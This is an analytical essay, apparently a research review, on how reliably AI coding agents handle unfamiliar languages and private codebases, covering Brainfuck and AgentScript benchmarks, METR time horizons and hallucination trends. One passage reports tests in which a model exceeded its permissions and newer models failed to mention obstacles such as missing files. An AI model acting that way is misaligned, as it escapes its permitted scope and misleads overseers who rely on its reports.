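        self.go_to(source); self.code += "[-"
        self.go_to(target); self.code += "+"
        self.go_to(source); self.code += "]"
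```

Starting from cell 0, the command `add(5, 2)` produces `>>>>>[-<<<+>>>]`. This moves to cell 5 and repeats a loop until that cell is zero. Each pass subtracts one from cell 5, moves three cells left, adds one to cell 2 and moves back. The generator, written in Python, counts the arrows, so if the agent later stores the total in cell 12, it changes one number and the generator recalculates them.

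Opus's real library also copied values, compared them and did arithmetic on decimal digits. The agent kept using the library for later problems. When a program failed, the agent corrected the Python and regenerated the Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 built a similar library.

Sharma and colleagues then forbade generators, so the agents had to write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Generators in JavaScript worked almost as well as those in Python. With Rust generators, GPT-5.4 still solved 79 problems, but Opus solved 55. The agents benefited mainly from having a familiar language in which to do the bookkeeping.

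The ban probably makes generators look a little more valuable than they are. To enforce it, the researchers removed the agents' shell, which the agents may also have used for other things, such as running many tests at once. Agents without generators still solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems, compared with 6% for the best model under prompting. Generators therefore account for much of the improvement, and the rest comes from other differences between the studies.

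Forbidding generators also caused large drops in Befunge-98, but Sharma and colleagues write on their summary page that it barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents solved those without a generator. The paper's appendix contradicts this for Whitespace, describing strong agents that built a generator before the first problem because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt a program made of invisible characters.

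This has little to do with hallucination. The Brainfuck interpreter treats every character except the eight commands as a comment, so a model can't call an invented function. Brainfuck programs fail because of code errors, such as an extra arrow. The reference card contains all the rules, and the weaker agents had the same card as GPT-5.4.

### Advice compared with working code

The weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build one that worked. Sharma and colleagues tested this by helping them in two ways. The first was written advice, drawn from Opus's sessions, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits and correct the generator instead of its output. The second added a small library of Python code from the strong agents' sessions, without any solved problems.

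| Problems solved out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, but with the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus on Brainfuck. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently could use the technique but couldn't build the tools for it. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the tools even when they were provided.

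A library for a new language might help less than this. The helper code came from sessions on the same 80 problems, so it contained the parts that those problems need. The Befunge-98 result is also hard to explain, because that library was a simulator for testing programs and the agents could already run an interpreter as often as they liked. Perhaps having the simulator as Python code made it easier to run many tests from one script.

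More interpreter runs helped only the agents that were already making progress. When the researchers varied the number of runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 solved more problems when allowed more runs, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom at every level. Opus did not succeed simply by writing more, since it solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 used.

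Examples can help when the new language resembles a known one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) added a model's own solutions to the prompt as examples after people had checked them. Accuracy rose from 17% to 31% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy. Sharma and Chopra point out that both languages derive from Python, so the examples could connect the new syntax to something familiar. They suggest that their own examples helped so little because Brainfuck and the others work in entirely different ways.

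### A language for describing chatbots

*AgentScript-Eval* (2026), published in November, is closer to real work than tests that use Brainfuck, a language companies don't write their software in. AgentScript is a domain-specific language from the business software company Salesforce. Developers use it to describe chatbots that deal with customers, by listing the topics a chatbot handles, the actions it can take and the rules it must follow. One action might look up an order from a customer's email address.

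The benchmark has 100 tasks. In 30 of them, the model has to write a chatbot from a description. In another 40, it has to repair a program that doesn't compile, usually with several faults. In the remaining 30, it has to fix a program that runs but behaves badly in some way. If the model's program compiles, the benchmark tests the chatbot in scripted conversations, typically five per task, and the program has to pass all of them.

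Claude Opus 4.8 got the best results, which varied a lot with the help it received:

| Set-up | Compiled | Fully passed | From scratch (of 30) | Repair (of 40) | Improve (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no help | 38 | 25 | 0 | 9 | 16 |
| One program, two examples | 60 | 21 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Agent without guidance | 64 | 33 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Agent with static documents | 89 | 28 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
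| Agent with a plugin | 86 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent with the plugin, guidance rewritten | 98 | 37 | 3 | 18 | 16 |

All five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored zero at writing a chatbot from scratch, but the prompt didn't explain AgentScript's syntax, so a model with little or no AgentScript in its training data could only guess. Gemma-4, an open-weight model with only 31 billion parameters, wrote the most programs that compiled, 48 out of 100, which suggests that general ability mattered little when the models were guessing at syntax. When the prompt included two example programs, Opus wrote three working chatbots.

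The first score, which the paper calls pass@3, counts a task as solved if the model's one program works in at least one of three runs. Pass@3 usually means that the model writes three programs and at least one of them works. The same chatbot can behave differently from run to run, so one that handles every conversation correctly in half of its runs would pass at least one of three independent runs 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. The 25% is therefore a generous estimate of how often the program would work on a single run.

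The paper is inconsistent about how the agents were scored. In most places, it says that the benchmark graded the agent's final draft from one run, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to the agents. But one passage in the appendix says that the benchmark used the best draft from the whole session, in which case the agents had extra chances too.

The agents could also run their drafts against the same checks that decided their score, an advantage few real projects offer. With the rewritten guidance, 98 programs compiled, but only 37 of them passed every check. Another 40 passed some checks, and 21 passed none. GPT-5 showed a similar gap between compiling and passing on the harder Cangjie tasks.

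### Guidance that helped and guidance that hurt

Three of the agent set-ups included guidance on how to write, inspect and test AgentScript programs. The first supplied static documents. The second was a working plugin with 40 sets of instructions and various tools. Its main guide to writing AgentScript was 830 lines. For the third, the researchers cut this guide to 461 lines and moved the details into separate files that the agent could open when it needed them. The total amount of text hardly changed.

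This reorganisation raised the number of tasks Opus fully passed from 14 to 37, a difference too large to put down to chance. Opus had done much worse with the first version of the plugin than with no guidance, even though more of its programs compiled. The paper concludes that how guidance is written matters more than how it is delivered.

The results for Sonnet 5 don't support that as clearly. It passed 20 tasks without guidance, 27 with the static documents, 16 with the first plugin and 23 with the rewritten one. It did best with the static documents, but differences this small could be due to chance.

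For Opus, the benefit of good guidance over none is also less certain than the benefit of rewriting bad guidance. Opus solved only four more tasks with the rewritten guidance than with no guidance. It solved more repair tasks (18 versus 10) but slightly fewer of the other two types. The gain in compiled programs, from 64 to 98, is much clearer. Good documentation seems to have helped Opus write valid AgentScript without doing much to make the chatbots behave correctly.

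Written advice helped agents almost not at all in the Brainfuck experiments, but that advice was about strategy, and the agents already had the rules of the language. The AgentScript guidance described the language itself, which Opus otherwise had to work out from compiler errors and any program that came with the task. A company might therefore need to provide both a manual for an unfamiliar language and working code for the parts the agent can't build.

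### Why the two results differ

The low AgentScript scores can't be due to a weaker model, since Opus 4.8 is a newer version of Opus 4.6, which solved 87% of the esoteric problems. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the data rule out some of these differences as explanations more firmly than others.

Documentation explains part of the difference. The esoteric languages have public manuals, and every prompt included a reference card. AgentScript also has a public developer guide, but according to *AgentScript-Eval*, public collections of code contain no AgentScript. Without guidance, 36 of Opus's 100 programs failed to compile. With the best guidance, only two failed to compile, but another 61 compiled and were still unsuccessful. A lack of documentation can't explain those 61 failures unless the guidance left out what the programs' fields do.

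A simple lack of feedback isn't the explanation either. The AgentScript agents could run the checks that decided their score, while the Brainfuck agents never saw the inputs or expected outputs of the hidden tests. But the quality of the feedback may matter. A Brainfuck program always gives the same output for the same input, whereas an AgentScript chatbot may pass a check once and fail it the next time, so an agent can't be sure whether its last change helped.

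The size and difficulty of the AgentScript tasks could explain many of the failures, and the data can't separate this effect from that of the unfamiliar language. The esoteric problems are easy, as the perfect scores in Python show, but nobody has measured how often the same models would succeed at the AgentScript tasks in a familiar language. If Opus 4.8 could build only half of these chatbots in Python, the unfamiliar language would explain a much smaller part of its failures.

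The agents also worked under different conditions. In the esoteric languages they had no time limit, and they could use a library written for one problem in all the later ones. Each AgentScript task had a limit of 15 minutes or 50 turns and started in a new workspace, so an agent that discovered how a field works couldn't use that knowledge in the next task. A company could easily fix this by letting its agents keep notes.

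*AgentScript-Eval* itself emphasises another explanation, that parts of the language look like plain English but have precise effects. For example, if a developer turns on the `require_user_confirmation` setting for an action that only looks something up, the chatbot needlessly stops to ask the customer for permission. A program can also assign an action's results to the wrong variables and still compile.

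A model can easily misread a setting that seems to need no explanation. In Brainfuck, by contrast, nobody would guess what `[-]` does from everyday English, so a model has to rely on the reference card, which is complete.

The 30 tasks that supply a working program with one behavioural fault offer a rough test of this explanation. Opus fixed 16 of them in a single attempt without help, 18 as an agent without guidance and 16 as an agent with the best guidance. The compiler couldn't help because the programs already compiled, and running the checks added little. This fits the idea that the main difficulty is understanding what the fields mean. But the paper doesn't report how many failures came from misunderstood fields, and the single attempts benefited from three runs. A better test would compare results on the same tasks with and without documentation that explains the effect of every field.

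If the paper's explanation is right, the remaining failures are mostly false beliefs about what real parts of the language do. An invented setting would normally stop the program from compiling, and agents with good guidance had almost eliminated such errors. Writing a generator wouldn't help much with the remaining failures, because a Python program can keep track of thousands of Brainfuck cells but can only write the correct value for `require_user_confirmation` if the agent already knows what the setting does.

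There don't seem to be published results on either benchmark for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. These models could hardly improve on GPT-5.4 in the four esoteric languages, although no agent in the June study attempted Unlambda. Their AgentScript scores would be more informative, because even the best agent tested failed 63 of its 100 tasks.

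## Whether reliability is rising fast enough

The fourth part of the claim is that better models won't fix the problem soon. Low scores in Cangjie or on a private codebase matter much less if agents will be reliable on such code in a year or two.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of that speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a curve fitted to the results predicts how success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length *t*,

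P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person. METR's professionals start each task with little context, as a new employee would. The tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can score, while work on a private codebase with unwritten rules is usually much messier.

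The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR found a doubling time of only 89 days for models released since the start of 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

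Estimates of time horizons this long are uncertain. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. None of those tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that took eight hours or more. The November tasks include much longer ones, but most of their human completion times are also estimates.

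The growth rate seems more certain than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler needs more data from METR to test for this.

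### The gap between 50% and 80%

An employer needs more than a coin toss, so the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple link between the two. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then halves with each additional *h* of task length:

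P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the earlier formula for long runs, with minutes in place of steps. It gives 80% success at 0.32 × *h*, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours should have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours.

The reported ratios are lower than that, and for a while they seemed to be falling. An online commentator, tdko, noted METR's figures for o3 (20 minutes at 80% and 92 at 50%) and GPT-5 (25 and 137 minutes), which give ratios of 0.22 and 0.18. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 63 minutes at 80% and about 14.5 hours at 50%, a ratio of 0.07. Models appeared to be learning to do much longer tasks without becoming dependable on short ones.

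Part of the drop came from a mistake in METR's software. In March, METR (2026) explained that a penalty term had made the curves too shallow. Removing the term cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon stayed a little above an hour, so the ratio is probably closer to 0.1.

Much of what remains may come from the shape of the curve. Under the logistic formula, a strong model should succeed almost every time on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there make the whole curve shallower. METR refitted the curve as though Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the assumed record was better than the real one. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum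 changes applied to Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be close to 0.3, about what Ord's model predicts.

There is also little evidence that the ratio differs between models. METR normally estimates a separate β for each model, but it found that a single β for all models predicts held-out results better. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirmed this finding. Under METR's formula, one shared β means one shared ratio, so the apparent decline from o3 to Opus 4.6 could be noise.

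Nguyen and Fithian also found that, across 228 tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's 80% horizon from three minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to five hours could require a much larger one. That might be why growth in 80% horizons seemed to slow after they reached about 20 minutes.

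Some analysts think the published 80% horizons are far too long. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that these horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the 80% horizon more than the easy ones raise it. By this analysis, the published figures are about ten times too long, and Opus 4.6's horizon would be a few minutes instead of an hour. METR's own checks mostly point the other way. The 80% horizon is therefore much less certain than its two-digit precision suggests, though an error in its level matters less for the growth rate.

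### The same task, many times

On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This seems to differ from Ord's model, which implies that an AI has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at a task whose length equals its 50% horizon.

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. On a randomly chosen task, its chance of succeeding six times out of six is 34%, compared with 1.6% if each attempt were a coin toss. Its chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts is 66%, compared with 98% for coin tosses. Trying again therefore helps much less than you would expect from the average, and an agent that has succeeded at a task before is much more likely to succeed at it again.

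This helps an employer who repeatedly gives an agent the same sort of job, since a trial run shows which jobs to hand over. It helps less in software engineering, where the next ticket usually differs from the last, so the employer would need to know in advance which group a new task belongs to.

Nguyen and Fithian also had to account for the fact that an AI's repeated attempts at a task agree more often than the task's difficulty and the AI's overall ability would predict. Some tasks evidently suit a particular AI for reasons other than these two factors. Agents' scores in the esoteric languages were also stable from session to session, so results on unfamiliar work are not necessarily erratic.

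*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that reliability lags behind accuracy in tests of 14 models on two benchmarks. Those models predate the current generation, and neither benchmark tests writing code in an unfamiliar domain.

### What each further nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy argued in his interview with Patel that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. An impressive demonstration reaches the first nine, with most of the work still ahead. Karpathy was drawing on his time leading work on self-driving cars at Tesla, where he said the team got through two or three nines in about five years.

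This fits an exponential trend better than it might seem. The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, roughly that of Opus 4.6, and assumes all horizons double every four months. It compares Ord's model with a METR curve that has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

| Success rate required | Horizon, Ord's model | Months until it reaches 12 hours | Horizon, METR's curve | Months until it reaches 12 hours |
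|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | 12 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 7 | 70 minutes | 13 |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 11 | 18 minutes | 21 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 24 | 19 seconds | 45 |

If agents' time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, their reliability on a task of fixed length gains another nine about every 13 months in Ord's model and every 22 months on METR's curve. So Karpathy can be right that every nine takes the same amount of work, and agents can still reach 99% within a few years. Whether the second or third nine is worth waiting for depends on the job.

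The 99% row is an illustration, not a forecast. The two curves fit the middle of the data about equally well but differ by a factor of more than 30 at 99%, which is why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR does expect the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar to each other.

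Doubling could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributed much of the recent speed to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which can't keep growing at that pace for long. Its author expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. At that rate, another nine of reliability would take about two years in Ord's model and more than three on METR's curve. The November figure of 3.6 months doesn't show a slowdown yet.

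### Whether newer models hallucinate less

Time horizons count failures of every kind. Hallucination has its own trend, and it has moved in both directions.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report from April 2025, compared the two models with the older o1 on questions about people. The older model hallucinated on 16% of the questions, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI said o3 made more correct claims and more false ones because it made more claims overall.

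A model can give fewer wrong answers by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more often. OpenAI published an example of the second when it released the paper by Kalai and colleagues. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. It made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, although it also gave slightly fewer correct answers.

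AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, separates the two effects. It has 6,000 questions in fields that include software engineering. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate covers only the other questions, and is the share of them on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. The overall share of wrong answers is therefore

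wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had the highest accuracy of any model tested at the time, about 54%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. It answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out three months later with similar accuracy but a hallucination rate of about 50%, so it answered only about 23% of questions wrongly. A developer can therefore make a model abstain much more often within three months, even when its knowledge hardly changes.

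Abstaining may be the more valuable of the two for an agent, because an agent that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. In an unfamiliar domain, more public training data will not supply the name, so the agent has to notice that it is guessing.

It is unclear how far this carries over to code, because a model writing an import statement has no natural place to write "I don't know", and because the factual tests ask about things that people have written down. The models Churilov tested in 2026 invented packages nearly as often as commercial models two or three years older, and making models larger did little to reduce invented Rust packages.

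Agents' honesty about their own work has also improved unevenly. OpenAI reports that in one test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new Sol model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file.

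Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions, so the harness can partly compensate for the problem. The regression still matters for unsupervised work, because an agent is likely to run into missing files in an unfamiliar codebase, and a person who isn't told about them has no reason to look.

### Real work inside the AI companies

METR chose tasks that a program can score. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began publishing how well agents do on work that the companies' own staff assign, and the results are much lower.

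OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company's systems could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), examined where the agents performed unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

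A model with a 40-hour horizon should complete a three-hour task about 95% of the time by Ord's formula, or 82% by the shallower METR curve in the table. The observed 46% is far below both, although some of the agents were probably not running on the newest model.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted the companies' figures into 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 12 at OpenAI, or 16 after an adjustment that Faisal cites. Naam, an investor, then extrapolated from the same models' scores on other benchmarks to estimate the horizons METR's chart would predict. Those estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR didn't measure any of these horizons, so part of the gap could be an error in the extrapolation.

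Impossible assignments could also explain some of it, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the jobs staff give an agent are impossible or too vague to complete, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. An 80% horizon is therefore very sensitive to such jobs, which human engineers would fail too.

If OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two and a half hours, their 80% horizon of 12 to 16 minutes is about a tenth of their 50% horizon. The corrected ratio for Opus 4.6, a different company's model tested on different tasks, is similar, so the low ratio is probably not just an artefact of METR's curve. On real work, jobs of the same length seem to vary so much in difficulty that agents reach 80% success only on very short ones.

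### The case for waiting

People who expect the barrier to disappear can point to a long record of forecasts that were too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

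Forecasts of time horizons have also been too low. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a working week, which is about the optimistic end of Cotra's forecast.

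Methods that would help in unfamiliar domains also exist already. Further training, a syntax summary and tools that agents write for themselves have each sharply raised scores in programming languages that were rare in the models' training data. A company could combine better models with documentation, compiler feedback and some further training. Each would lower the error rate or help agents repair a larger share of their errors.

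But predictions about reliability have a more mixed record than predictions about benchmark scores. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the commentator tdko compared it with the fast-growth line from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. That line reached four hours by the end of the year, and tdko doubted that any model would match it. Opus 4.6, released the following February, had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Someone who expected rapid growth would have been right about the 50% horizon over those months but wrong about the 80% horizon.

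### Why private domains might stay behind

The rapid gains have mostly come where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which an automatic check can easily supply. A company's billing rules have no public collection of solved examples and no complete set of tests, so a model has little to practise on. Public benchmark results may improve without giving model developers any better information about areas like this.

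METR's November update gives some support to this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

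OpenAI's results are a problem for the argument about missing data. OpenAI owns its code, employs the people who wrote it and can train its models on whatever it likes, but its agents still failed three-quarters of the complex inference tasks. Either the company hasn't used those advantages for this work, or something other than missing data and missing checks is holding the agents back, perhaps unclear assignments or the difficulty of the tasks.

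AI can be much less capable in one field than in another and still improve as quickly in both. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that the time horizon for operating a computer by looking at the screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, though it found similar exponential growth in the fields it examined. If the horizons in two fields both double every four months, a 40-fold gap is a delay of 21 months and a 100-fold gap is a delay of 27. Performance on an unfamiliar codebase might likewise be a year or two behind performance on public code and improve at the same speed. But if its trend is slower, the gap widens every month. Naam reports that this happened to OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

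### Trends measured in unfamiliar domains

No one seems to have measured a time horizon for a rare programming language or a private library, and the few trends that come close have little in common beyond their direction.

In Haskell, OpenAI's models improved over three generations but stayed at about two-thirds of their score in Java. Scores on the private tasks in SWE-Bench Pro also rose, and the newer models' private scores were a little closer to their public ones. The third case, OpenAI's internal work, covers only a few months, and some of it is research rather than software engineering. Outsiders also don't know how much of the company's own code goes into training, so the work may be familiar to the models.

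Overall scores are a poor substitute for such measurements. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scores 67 on an index of coding-agent tests, only two points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the private codebases in Real-SWE, its success rate was twice Sol's, though with only ten tasks the difference could be partly luck. But agents that performed similarly on public Python tasks also differed widely in the esoteric languages, and an index that mixes many tasks can easily hide a large change in one kind of work.

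Progress in rare languages is also hard to track. A higher score in Gleam next year could mean that models have become better at learning new languages, or that they have trained on more Gleam. A company can avoid this problem by testing models on its own codebase. It could set aside 20 finished tickets and the tests its engineers wrote for them, keep both away from the model developers, and run every new model on each ticket eight times. Twenty tickets would only give a success rate to within about 20 percentage points, but reusing them would make changes between models easier to see. Counting the tickets that an agent gets right in all eight runs would show, unlike an average, whether it is becoming dependable.
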